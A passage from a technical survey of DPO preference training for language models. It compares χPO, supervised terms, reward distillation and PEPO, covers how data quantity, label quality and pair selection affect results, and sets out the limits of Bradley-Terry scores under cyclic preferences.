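At β = 0.1, DPO gives most of its probability to R2, a worthless response that appears nowhere in the data, and performs worse than the reference policy. S and F, the only responses in the data, both lose probability. Huang and colleagues point out that the same drop is seen in practice. At β = 0.05, the gap between DPO and χPO is even wider, with R2 at 99.5% under DPO and 5.1% under χPO.

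The difference comes from how strongly each penalty limits large increases in a rare response's probability. If rewards span a range R, the best policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's reference probability by up to roughly $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the penalty in χPO, the limit is roughly $1 + R/\beta$. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are about 22,000 and 11.

A larger β also helps DPO considerably, as the table shows. Huang and colleagues therefore built a second version with two prompts, in which a β large enough to protect the policy on one prompt limits its improvement on the other. With the best β for each method, χPO's error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, while DPO's can shrink no faster than $1/\log n$. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons at χPO's rate, but at DPO's fastest possible rate it requires squaring the number, for example from 10,000 to 100 million.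 This is a worst case with a deliberately restricted policy and an unlucky tie, but it rules out a general guarantee that tuning β will be enough.

### Replacing the penalty

χPO changes one line of DPO. In the implicit score, it replaces the log of the probability ratio $z = \pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z,$$

and it also clips very large margins. When a response becomes much more likely than it was under the reference policy, z grows far faster than log z. A given margin therefore requires a much smaller increase in probability.

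The new term corresponds to a penalty on the chi-squared divergence, which measures the average squared deviation of the ratio z from 1 under the reference policy. When the reference policy produced the data, the coverage coefficient is $C^{\pi} = 1 + 2D_{\chi^2}$, so the penalty grows with the possible error in the reward estimate. The logarithm is still needed because a chi-squared penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks the change of variables from reward to policy.

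The guarantee for χPO assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference policy generated the compared responses, that the network can represent the ideal policy under the new penalty, and that implicit scores are bounded. The shortfall against any policy $\pi^*$ is then at most proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}/n}$ if β is tuned to that policy's coverage. If the coverage is unknown, $C^{\pi^*}$ moves outside the square root. The bound also grows exponentially with the range of rewards, so it is more useful for understanding how the error scales than for deciding how many comparisons to buy.

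In their experiment, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the figures below are averages over three training runs:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
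| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is what Huang and colleagues consider a standard setup for DPO, and the difference there is smaller than the standard errors. χPO does better when training runs too long or β is too low. A developer who had already tuned training length and β would have gained little from χPO in this test, but a bad choice of either does much less harm with χPO than with DPO.

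### Adding a supervised term

A simpler remedy is to add the supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred response, $-\alpha\log\pi(y_w|x)$, to the DPO loss. This term goes to infinity as the probability of the preferred response approaches zero, so it rules out the worst minima in Corollary 1.

The effect of the supervised term depends on its weight α. In the egg example, the combined loss with α = 1 is lowest at θ ≈ 0.82, where A has a probability of 44% and D has 29%. With α = 0.1, it is lowest at θ ≈ 1.74, where D has 77%. Yan and colleagues, who also propose a supervised term, describe a trade-off between preventing these failures and learning from the preferences.

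The theoretical version averages log π(y|x) over the reference policy's responses, and earlier proofs gave it a guarantee that requires the data to cover only one good policy. According to Huang and colleagues, those proofs require the set of possible reward functions to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its members. The set of functions that a fixed-size neural network can represent is generally not convex.

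In the four-response counterexample, the supervised term is equal for the two candidate policies, because they differ only in which rare response they favour and the reference policy gives both rare responses the same probability. No value of α can break this tie. If the policy could also represent the average of the two reward functions, in which R1 and R2 are each worth 0.5, the term would favour that average. At β = 0.1, S would then receive about 97% of the probability.

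For the two-prompt version, Huang and colleagues proved that when β is below $1/(2\log n)$, there is at least a 6% probability that the policy trained with the combined loss falls short of the safe policy by at least 1/16. For a larger β, the shortfall is at least proportional to $1/\log n$, as for plain DPO. The added term may still help in practice, but it has no general guarantee for neural networks.

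### Distilling reward models

Reward model distillation replaces the labels with differences between a reward model's scores. For two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt, the loss is

$$\left(r(y_1) - r(y_2) - [s(y_1) - s(y_2)]\right)^2.$$

The targets are finite, so the margins no longer grow without bound. But this loss also depends only on ratios. If the egg dataset contains only the pair A and B, distillation fixes the ratio of their probabilities but not their sum.

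The guarantee therefore assumes much broader data. Fisch and colleagues proved that distillation finds the best policy for the given reward if the training pairs can include every possible response. These pairs need no human labels, so a developer could generate new ones cheaply and have the reward model score D as well. Whether D gets a sensible score depends on the reward model, which was trained on the same few comparisons, and the proof does not address errors in the reward.

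To allow for such errors, Fisch and colleagues proposed using several reward models. The policy should improve on the reference policy even according to the model that rates the improvement lowest. To find such a policy, they search among the policies that the individual reward models imply and choose the one closest to the reference policy. They measure closeness by the average of $\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)$ over the reference policy's responses, which equals a supervised term plus a constant. Huang and colleagues count this method among those that need convexity. In their counterexample, the two candidate policies are equally close to the reference policy, so the rule could still choose the wrong one.

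The set of reward models also has to be chosen well. If none of them is accurate, caution does not help. If the set is too varied, almost any change to the policy scores badly under at least one model, so training barely changes the policy.

In the summarisation test with skewed lengths, Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. The version using all five generally performed best when the longer summary won at most half of the comparisons in the full training set. The policy often matched a reward model with the opposite length bias to the policy's own training data. An ensemble made from successive checkpoints of one reward model did not improve results. The benefit therefore seems to depend on knowing which bias to vary, which a developer may not know.

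On Anthropic's ordinary helpfulness data, the five-model version beat the starting model 65.8% of the time, barely more often than distillation from one reward model did. Fisch and colleagues also tried a pessimistic version of DPO, which adds the closeness penalty to the DPO loss without a separate reward model. It did no better than the distillation methods in the summarisation test, which suggests much of the gain there came from the reward model.

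### When another model wrote the responses

The guarantees for χPO and the supervised term require knowing the model that generated the responses, or a policy close enough to it. Developers often know neither. UltraFeedback, for instance, mixes responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities are not public.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) introduces PEPO, a method that uses disagreement between policies in place of knowledge of the data distribution. PEPO splits the comparisons into equal parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly modified DPO loss. To save memory, it trains each policy as a small set of extra weights attached to the same base model. It then gives each response the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to it,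 after a correction for each prompt, and rescales the results.

Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.35, 0.05). Ignoring the correction, taking the lower probability for each response gives (0.5, 0.1, 0.05), which rescales to about (0.77, 0.15, 0.08). The third response's probability drops sharply because only one policy favoured it.

Rescaling over all possible texts is infeasible, so PEPO can draw a response from one policy and accept it with a probability that reflects how much the other policies agree. Generation is slow when the policies disagree. For their main experiments, Barla and colleagues used a faster version that applies the minimum token by token.

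Their guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy, and it doesn't require knowing how the data were generated. But it applies only when there are finitely many prompts and responses and each prompt-response pair has its own parameter, which excludes the shared parameters that caused the problem in the egg example. If every policy in the ensemble inherits the same bias towards friendly phrases, they may all agree on D.

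The numbers in the theorem are also far from practice. The error bound grows with the number of possible responses, and the required number of policies grows with the logarithm of that number. Even for 100 prompts with 10 responses each, the theorem would require 43 policies for 95% confidence. In the experiments, two or three policies were enough, and adding more made two of the models worse because each policy had less data.

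Barla and colleagues compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, a set of open-ended instructions, after training on UltraFeedback. The win rates are against the starting model, at each method's best epoch:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

DPO's win rate rose for the first few epochs and then dropped considerably on every model tested, while PEPO's levelled off once the ensemble was large enough. Choosing the DPO checkpoint with the lowest validation loss did not solve the problem, because a different checkpoint gave the best responses. These results are encouraging for PEPO, but they come from its developers, and part of its advantage may come from combining several policies at generation time, which the other methods do not do.

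### Coverage when preferences can cycle

The guarantees for χPO, the supervised term and PEPO all assume Bradley-Terry preferences. Huang and colleagues proved that without some assumption of this kind, covering one good policy is no longer enough. When preferences can cycle, there may be no best response. A common goal in that case is the von Neumann winner, a policy (usually a mixture of responses) that no other policy beats more than half the time.

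In their proof, no response is more than twice as likely under such a winner as in the data, so the data cover the winner very well. Yet for any learning method there is a case in which, on average, some rival beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time, however many comparisons the dataset contains. Under Bradley-Terry, comparing two responses with a common third one is enough to rank them. If preferences can cycle, those comparisons don't show which of the two would win, so the data must also cover the rivals that might beat the chosen policy.

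## How much preference data DPO needs in practice

The proofs above describe how DPO's error shrinks as comparisons accumulate, but a developer cannot use them to tell whether a thousand comparisons are enough. Experiments suggest that the number of pairs matters less than their content. In several tests, adding pairs for prompts already in the dataset had almost no effect, while using better responses or a better judge raised scores by several points with the same number of pairs.

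### What current datasets contain

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compares five open DPO datasets. The largest, TuluDPO, has about 270,000 pairs, and a mixture called ORPO has about 40,000. The others are UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and Code-Preference-Pairs, which contains only programming tasks. About half of the prompts in UltraFeedback and HelpSteer ask for information. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning make up 2% to 6% each, so a dataset of 40,000 prompts might have 800 to 2,400 about planning.

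The number of preference pairs per prompt in UltraFeedback depends on the version. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original has four responses per prompt, which allows six pairs. The version made for the Tulu 3 models has two responses, which allows one pair.

GPT-4 scored the responses in UltraFeedback, and humans rated those in HelpSteer. Djuhera and colleagues note that only a few datasets include human preference scores. Other datasets record which response won but not by how much. With a single such label per pair, nothing limits DPO's margin.

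### Whether machine labels have ended the shortage

Labels from a model are so easy to produce that their number hardly limits training. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them all with a reward model, which gives up to 19,900 possible pairs per prompt.

But these scores reflect the judge's preferences, so ten more scores from GPT-4 would not show whether 55% or 95% of people prefer response A. Djuhera and colleagues compared the recorded winners with those picked by an independent reward model, and the two matched on only 70% to 80% of pairs in four of the five datasets. If the labels and the reward model were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, 75% agreement would mean that each was wrong on about 15% of pairs. The real error rates are unknown, since neither source is a ground truth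 and many pairs may be near ties. Agreement was higher on the programming pairs, perhaps because syntax errors and missing features are easy to spot.

How much the judge matters is clearest in Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*. They took 2,302 school-level maths questions from GSM8K that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had answered correctly in every sampled attempt. For each question they paired the solution with the highest quality score against the one with the lowest. Both solutions had the right answer, so the label could only reflect differences such as clarity. They then changed the source of the scores:

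| Source of the scores | Accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 67.8% |
| Random numbers | 67.7% |
| The 1.7B model judging its own solutions | 69.3% |
| How certain the 1.7B model was of each token | 71.2% |
| A 30B model as judge | 75.5% |

On the same questions, the larger judge's labels produced five times the gain of the small model's own labels. Random labels did not change accuracy. This fits the earlier evidence that short DPO runs do not memorise noise, but a model could also memorise arbitrary choices between two correct solutions without getting worse at maths. Agreement with a strong judge cannot fully explain the gains, because the small model's rankings correlated slightly negatively with the larger judge's (−0.2), and training on them still produced a small gain. The test covered only one small model and one kind of task.

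Machine labels also depend on earlier preference data. The reward model that Djuhera and colleagues used had been fine-tuned on a mixture of preference datasets, so the number of pairs in a DPO dataset can understate how many comparisons went into producing it. With machine labels, the scarce data are the human judgements that developers need to train and check the labelling model.

### More pairs or more prompts

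Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, trained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, to continue Shakespeare's sonnets. Each pair set Shakespeare's own lines against lines from the model, so nobody had to label anything. The score is chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a continuation shares with the original:

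| Pairs | Prompts | Score before DPO | Best score with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 65 | 41.46 | 41.74 |
| 97 | 97 | 41.75 | 41.94 |
| 325 | 65 | 41.46 | 41.46 |

Training on five preference pairs per prompt did no better than training on one, but the experiment is weak evidence about the value of extra pairs. The differences were tiny, and the evaluation used only 12 poems. Repeated samples from one model before DPO had scores with a standard deviation of 0.28, as large as the biggest gain. The loss in the paper also leaves out the reference policy, so it is not quite standard DPO.

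A larger test points the same way. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey several constraints at once, such as a word limit, over a whole conversation. GPT-4o-mini checked each response against each constraint, and the response that met more of them won. They evaluated the models on SysBench, a set of 500 five-turn conversations:

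| Training data for DPO | Constraints met | Instructions with every constraint met |
|---|---|---|
| None (Llama 3.1 8B Instruct) | 71.9% | 55.9% |
| 5,000 pairs | 80.6% | 66.7% |
| 15,000 pairs | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| 20,000 pairs | 80.3% | 66.8% |

Quadrupling the data made less than half a point of difference, but the extra pairs came from sampling more responses to conversations already in the dataset. The result shows that additional pairs per prompt soon stop helping. Fifteen thousand pairs from new conversations might have helped more.

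Some evidence suggests that adding new prompts helps. Pan and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on 4,603 prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback, pairing the best response to each prompt with the worst. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for response length, rose from 12.7% to 20.9% with the smaller set and to 36.5% with the larger. The gain was nearly three times as large with nine times as many prompts, but the two sets also differed in their subjects and responses, so the larger gain can't be attributed to size alone.

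The variety of the preference data matters as well. In the comparison of five datasets, Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 57.9 to 70.7, the largest gain of the five. It also lowered the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, from 55.0 to 45.1. Training on the same pairs improved Qwen 2.5 7B's coding without lowering its ARC score, so the damage from narrow data depends on the model.

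Djuhera and colleagues also found that a smaller dataset can beat a larger one. They built a mixture called UltraMix from all five datasets, mostly keeping pairs with a well-written prompt and a winner that the reward model also preferred. It has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, Llama scored 56.0 with UltraMix and 54.0 with TuluDPO, and Qwen scored 62.1 and 59.6. UltraMix also scored higher on six other models.

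Quality filtering only partly explains UltraMix's lead over TuluDPO. Llama scored 54.2 with a first version of UltraMix containing 170,000 pairs, hardly better than with TuluDPO. Adding 17,000 pairs, chosen mainly for maths and code, raised the score to 55.4, and another 3,000 on information seeking and reasoning raised it to 56.0. A few thousand pairs can therefore be worth adding when they cover tasks that the existing data covers poorly. UltraMix also draws on five sources, so some of its lead may come from variety.

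### Better responses at the same size

Pan and colleagues used a reward model's scores to separate the effect of the winning response's quality from the effect of the gap between winner and loser. Better winners raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate by 7.1 to 8.7 points when the gap was held roughly constant. A wider gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points when the winners were unchanged.

They also offer a theoretical explanation. Suppose that, for a given prompt, winners come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and losers independently from $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

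$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y|x)}{\pi_l(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

DPO makes a response more likely if it is more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. If β is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference policy, the trained policy is the distribution of preferred responses, so it can be no better than they are. Replacing bad rejected responses with terrible ones changes little, because the ratio between a response's frequency in the two groups stays similar wherever preferred responses are common.

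Pan and colleagues conclude that the winning responses limit how well the policy can perform. At the usual settings, the formula implies a looser limit. When β = 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a response twice as common among winners as among losers has its reference probability multiplied by 1,024 before rescaling. The policy could then concentrate on the best of the winners and exceed their average. The independence assumption is also strong, since whether a response wins usually depends on what it was compared with.

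Xiao and colleagues tested how extreme the responses in a pair should be. The usual method pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. Sampling 200 responses per prompt instead of 5 brought this method no consistent gain on four models, and Llama 3 8B Instruct got worse. Choosing a winner about two standard deviations above the prompt's average score and a loser about two below worked better, giving Llama 3 8B Instruct a length-controlled win rate of 48.2%, about 3 points more than the usual method. When the loser was one standard deviation above average, the pair was too close and the win rate fell to 34.6%. The most extreme pairs had the lowest training loss but not the best results, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

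This is compatible with the UltraFeedback results of Pan and colleagues, where using the worst response as the loser gave the highest win rate. Their worst response was the lowest of five quality levels, while the worst of 200 samples is a much rarer kind of failure. Xiao and colleagues recommend a recipe that fits both findings, with the worst of five samples as the loser and the best of as many as the developer's budget allows as the winner.

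A winner can also be better overall but worse on a particular constraint, and training on that pair can teach the model to break the constraint. In the instruction-following study, only 63% of ordinary pairs had a winner that did at least as well as the loser on every constraint. Huang, Lin and colleagues therefore rewrote the instructions to suit the winner. For example, if the winner had broken a limit of 200 words, the instruction became "at least 200 words". After training on 5,000 pairs, the model met 83.5% of constraints with their method and 80.6% with DPO. This 2.9-point gain is far larger than what DPO gained from 15,000 additional pairs, but part of it may come from their loss, which also requires a larger margin when two responses differ on more constraints.

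### Setting β when labels are unreliable

β should be larger when the preference labels are less reliable. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) used small language models to supervise larger ones. The small model wrote the example answers for supervised training, and a classifier built from the same model then chose between the larger model's responses. On GSM8K, they compared the classifier's labels with oracle labels based on the correct answers and with an even mixture of the two. With oracle labels, smaller values of β consistently gave better results. As the labels got worse, small values began to harm the model, and with the classifier's labels alone, only a suitably large β improved it.

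A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, which limits the damage from each wrong label and the benefit of each correct one equally. This was a serious drawback here because the larger model had learned errors from the example answers and needed a big correction.

The effect of label noise also depends on the number of labels per pair. Suppose 80% of people prefer A and 20% of all labels are flipped at random, so that A wins 68% of the time. With many labels per pair, the noise would only make DPO's margin too small, at 0.75 instead of 1.386. With one label per pair, it raises the share of pairs that point the wrong way from 20% to 32%. The classifier's errors were probably harder to correct than random flips, since Ye and colleagues expect such mistakes to be systematic. If a judge always accepts the same faulty reasoning, collecting more of its labels will not average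 the error away.

They also ran a study in which paid workers made 1,000 comparisons per round, with no more than a minute for each. A small β brought quick gains that soon levelled off, while a large one improved the model slowly. Of the values tried in the first round, 0.1 worked best. Overall, the results looked more like those with the oracle than those with the classifier, so comparing everyday answers seems fairly easy even in a hurry.

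When the example answers are also unreliable, the comparisons may be more useful for correcting those answers than for DPO. Ye and colleagues used comparisons to decide whether a model-written answer should replace an example answer, then repeated the supervised training from scratch on the corrected examples. This beat DPO in all four of their simulated settings and in the human study. They did not test RLHF with a separate reward model, so the method may not have the same advantage over it.

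### DPO and a reward model trained on the same comparisons

Since RLHF fits its reward model to the same comparisons with the same loss, any saving in data has to come from how the two methods generalise. In one idealised case there is no difference. Let φ(y) be a list of numerical features of a response, and suppose the policy's log-probability is a weighted sum θ·φ(y) minus a constant for the prompt. If the reference policy has the same form, with weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$, the DPO margin is

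$$\beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})\cdot\big(\varphi(y_w)-\varphi(y_l)\big).$$

A reward model that scores responses as w·φ(y) predicts the label from $w\cdot(\varphi(y_w)-\varphi(y_l))$. DPO on a log-linear policy with the same features fits the same logistic regression, with $w = \beta(\theta-\theta_{\text{ref}})$. Solving the KL-penalised problem for this reward recovers θ, so DPO and RLHF produce the same policy whenever the best weights are finite, even on unlabelled prompts.

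This equivalence doesn't hold for real networks. A reward model typically computes one number from its internal representation of the whole response, while DPO's implicit score adds up changes in the log-probability of every token. The two networks could fit the training pairs equally well and still rank responses to a new kind of prompt differently.

The evidence on which method does better is mixed. Pan and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which DPO was more sensitive than PPO to the quality of the data, and its performance dropped more when the training responses were unlike the base model's own. But PPO also trains on fresh responses, so these results do not isolate the effect of the reward model. Fisch and colleagues gave both approaches the same comparisons, and the reward model clearly helped only on the skewed summarisation data. Those tests used the same kinds of prompt as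 in training, so they do not show how well each method transfers to unfamiliar ones.

A separate reward model can also score responses to new prompts without new labels, but developers who use DPO can get the same benefit by using a reward model to choose the pairs, as Xiao and colleagues did.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Generating another response costs much less than paying someone to compare two. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) therefore proposes generating many responses per prompt and sending only the most informative pairs to annotators. The method selects all the pairs before collecting any labels, so it suits projects that send out comparisons in one batch.

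The egg example from the previous section shows why some pairs are more informative. Its one parameter, θ, controlled how strongly the policy favoured friendly phrases, and with β = 1 the margin between two responses was θ times the difference in their number of phrases, d. For a logistic model, one label carries information about θ equal to

$$d^2\,p(1-p),$$

where p is the probability that the first response wins. Responses A and B differ by one phrase, and B and D by three. If θ is near zero, each pair is close to an even split, so a label on B and D carries nine times as much information as a label on A and B.

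The advantage depends on the true value of θ, which the labels are meant to estimate. If θ is 1, comparing B and D is only about twice as informative as comparing A and B, because the outcome has become predictable. If θ is 2, comparing A and B is almost five times as informative as comparing B and D. Han and colleagues note that earlier work on paired comparisons had the same difficulty.

With many parameters, a matrix replaces this single number. Han and colleagues proved matching upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO policy falls short of the best one, and the choice of pairs affects the bounds only through that matrix. The matrix gives more weight to errors that would change the final policy, so a design does not use labels on differences that hardly affect what the model writes. In tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, their designs consistently used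 labels more efficiently than common ways of choosing pairs.

Selecting labels after collecting them can also help. Ye and colleagues found that one round of DPO on the 15% of comparisons in which their classifier was most confident gave 36% accuracy on GSM8K, against 32% with all the comparisons. In the human study, the most confident 30% worked best. This improves the training data but doesn't reduce the annotation work, because every comparison has already been labeled.

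The theory behind choosing pairs in advance assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can cycle, skipping a comparison that looks redundant under that model may leave a cycle undetected.

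## Why scores cannot represent cyclic preferences

DPO gives each response a single implicit score, so its predictions for different pairs are tied together. For any three responses A, B and C, the score differences sum to zero:

$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

The score differences around any three responses sum to zero because each score is added once and subtracted once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each score difference equals the log-odds of a preference, so the log-odds must also sum to zero. If they don't, no scores can reproduce the preferences, regardless of the number of labels or the size of the network.

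The condition is also sufficient. If the log-odds sum to zero around every three responses, we can pick one response as a fixed opponent and score every response by its log-odds against that opponent. The difference between any two scores then equals the log-odds between those two responses, so longer loops don't need to be checked separately.

### A cycle that leaves the policy unchanged

The three annotators in the medical example, who cared about accuracy, brevity and tone, produced a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. The log-odds of each preference are ln 2, or 0.693, so the sum around the cycle is 3 ln 2, about 2.08.

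If the data include all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal. Each response wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one response and loses two-thirds with the other, so at equal scores the gradients from its two pairs cancel. The loss is convex in the scores, so no other scores fit better.

Equal implicit scores mean that training has multiplied every response's probability by the same factor. The probabilities must still sum to 1, so the factor is 1 and DPO returns the reference policy, whatever the value of β. This is the same policy DPO would return if annotators were indifferent between all three answers. The loss stays at 0.693 per label, while a predictor that knew the true probabilities would achieve 0.637. (With unequal majorities or unequal numbers of comparisons, DPO does favour some responses, as the next section explains.)

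### Preferences that fit a ranking but not scores

Bradley-Terry scores can fail to represent preferences even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.6. The odds are 1.5 in each case, so Bradley-Terry requires odds of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for A against C, a probability of about 0.69. If people prefer A to C with probability 0.9, the majority preferences still rank A above B and B above C, but no Bradley-Terry scores match all three probabilities.

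Such numbers can arise when one response is divisive. For example, two equally large groups might both prefer A to C 90% of the time but disagree about B. The first group dislikes B, preferring A to B 97% of the time and B to C only 23% of the time. The second group likes B, preferring A to B only 23% of the time and B to C 97% of the time. Each group's preferences follow Bradley-Terry, up to rounding, but the pooled preferences are 60% for A over B, 60% for B over C and 90% for A over C.

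Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved what training recovers in such cases. The logistic loss selects the scores whose predicted probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often the data compare it. When Bradley-Terry holds, a perfect fit exists and the weights don't affect the target. When it fails, they determine where the errors fall:

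| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True preference | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Fit if the data never compare A with C | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| Fit if the data compare all pairs equally often | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| Fit if the data compare A with C ten times as often | 74% | 74% | 89% |

The second row is the most misleading. The scores fit every recorded comparison perfectly, so the dataset contains no evidence that the prediction for A against C is wrong by 21 points.

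Pukdee and colleagues also proved that a dataset always fits the Bradley-Terry model if its winners and losers are drawn independently of each other, as Pan and colleagues assumed in their formula for the DPO policy. A developer would meet this condition by taking every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. But the resulting scores would reflect how the developer built the pairs, and people's preferences among the same responses could still form a cycle.

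### Measuring the failure with triangle-curl

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the zero-sum condition into a measure of how far preferences are from fitting any scores. Let f(y, y′) be the log-odds that people prefer y to y′, and draw three responses to a prompt independently from the distribution that supplies the compared responses. The triangle-curl is

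$$\mathcal{I}=\mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(y_1,y_2)+f(y_2,y_3)+f(y_3,y_1)\big)^2\right],$$

averaged over prompts. Squaring prevents positive and negative sums from cancelling. Wills and colleagues proved that the triangle-curl is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, ignoring combinations with zero probability. The term "curl" comes from combinatorial Hodge theory, which separates pairwise comparisons into a part that scores explain and a part that circulates around loops.

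In the two-thirds cycle, three random draws are all different with probability 2/9. The log-odds then sum to ±2.08, whose square is 4.32. If any two draws coincide, the sum is zero, so the triangle-curl is 2/9 × 4.32 = 0.961. For the 60%, 60% and 90% preferences, the triangle-curl is 0.427, nearly half as large, even though they contain no cycle.

The excess loss is the amount by which a model's average loss exceeds that of a predictor that knows every true probability. Wills and colleagues proved an upper bound on the lowest excess loss that a given class of score functions can achieve:

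$$\text{excess loss}\;\le\;\tfrac18\,(\text{approximation error})+\tfrac{1}{24}\,\mathcal{I}.$$

The derivation splits the log-odds into the closest set of score differences and a remainder. The scores in that set are each response's average log-odds against a randomly drawn opponent. The approximation error measures how closely the model can match these score differences, and a larger network can reduce it. The remainder's mean square is one third of the triangle-curl. Since an error of e in the log-odds adds at most e²/8 to the loss, the factor on the triangle-curl is 1/8 × 1/3 = 1/24.

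They also proved a lower bound of δ²/6 times the triangle-curl, assuming both the true probabilities and the model's predictions stay between δ and 1 − δ. The next table checks both bounds on the three-response cycle for majorities of different sizes, with δ as large as each majority allows. Losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Majority in each pair | Triangle-curl | Lower bound | Actual excess loss | Upper bound |
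|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.961 | 0.018 | 0.038 | 0.040 |
| 90% | 9.66 | 0.016 | 0.245 | 0.402 |
| 99% | 42.2 | 0.0007 | 0.425 | 1.760 |
| 100% | infinite | none | 0.462 | none |

The actual excess loss for the two-thirds cycle is two thirds of the 0.057 gap between 0.693 and 0.637, because under independent sampling a third of the pairs contain the same response twice and add no excess loss. The upper bound is within about 6% of the true value here, but as majorities grow, it becomes loose and the lower bound becomes nearly useless.

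### What the bounds assume

The theory does not cover the last row of the table, because Wills and colleagues assume that the log-odds have a finite mean square. This excludes deterministic preferences, where one response always wins, as happens when an LLM judge always returns the same label for the same pair or when annotators are truly unanimous on a pair. The excess loss remains finite in such cases, so the difficulty comes from measuring preferences in log-odds. Wills and colleagues suggest truncation as a possible workaround.

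They also assume that the two responses in a pair are drawn independently from one distribution, but many DPO datasets pair the best of several responses with the worst. They further assume that presentation order doesn't affect the preference. A judge that favours whichever response it reads first would violate this.

For a finite dataset, Wills and colleagues separate three sources of error. If training finds the scores with the lowest loss on n independent comparisons, then with probability at least 1 − α the excess loss is at most

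$$\underbrace{C\,(LN)^{-4a/d}}_{\text{model capacity}}+\underbrace{\tfrac{1}{24}\mathcal{I}}_{\text{structural error}}+\underbrace{8\,\mathfrak{R}_n+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\alpha)}{2n}}}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

L and N set the network's depth and width, d is the number of inputs, and a (at most 1) describes how smoothly the ideal score varies with those inputs. $\mathfrak{R}_n$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class of networks can fit random labels. M is the largest possible loss on one comparison, which is finite because all scores in the theorem are clipped to a fixed range.

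More data reduces the last term and a larger network reduces the first, though a larger network can also raise $\mathfrak{R}_n$. Neither changes the triangle-curl. If scores are clipped to between −3 and 3 and α is 5%, the square-root term alone is 0.163 for 10,000 comparisons. At about 166,000 comparisons, it falls to 0.040, which equals the structural term in the two-thirds cycle. With a small dataset, estimation error makes up most of the bound even when preferences are cyclic. Because the bound is worst-case, the actual estimation error may be much smaller.

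The capacity term is even further from practice. With 100 inputs and the smoothest case the theorem allows, halving the term would require the product of depth and width to grow by a factor of about 33 million. The theorem also builds the policy from a separate score network, while a language model produces probabilities token by token. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying which errors can be reduced than for predicting their size.

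Wills and colleagues ran no experiments, and they leave an estimator of triangle-curl to future work. Sparse data would make one hard to build because it requires labels on all three pairs among three responses, and a single label per pair implies infinite log-odds. Even the directions of single labels are only weak evidence of a cycle. In the two-thirds cycle, one label per pair would form a loop 33% of the time, compared with 25% if annotators were indifferent between all three responses.

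### What the accuracy measure leaves out

Wills and colleagues also relate the loss to what they call the policy's contextual preference accuracy. The policy is correct on a pair if the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the other's is higher than under the reference policy, and half correct if the ratio is unchanged. They proved that this accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most the square root of twice the excess loss.

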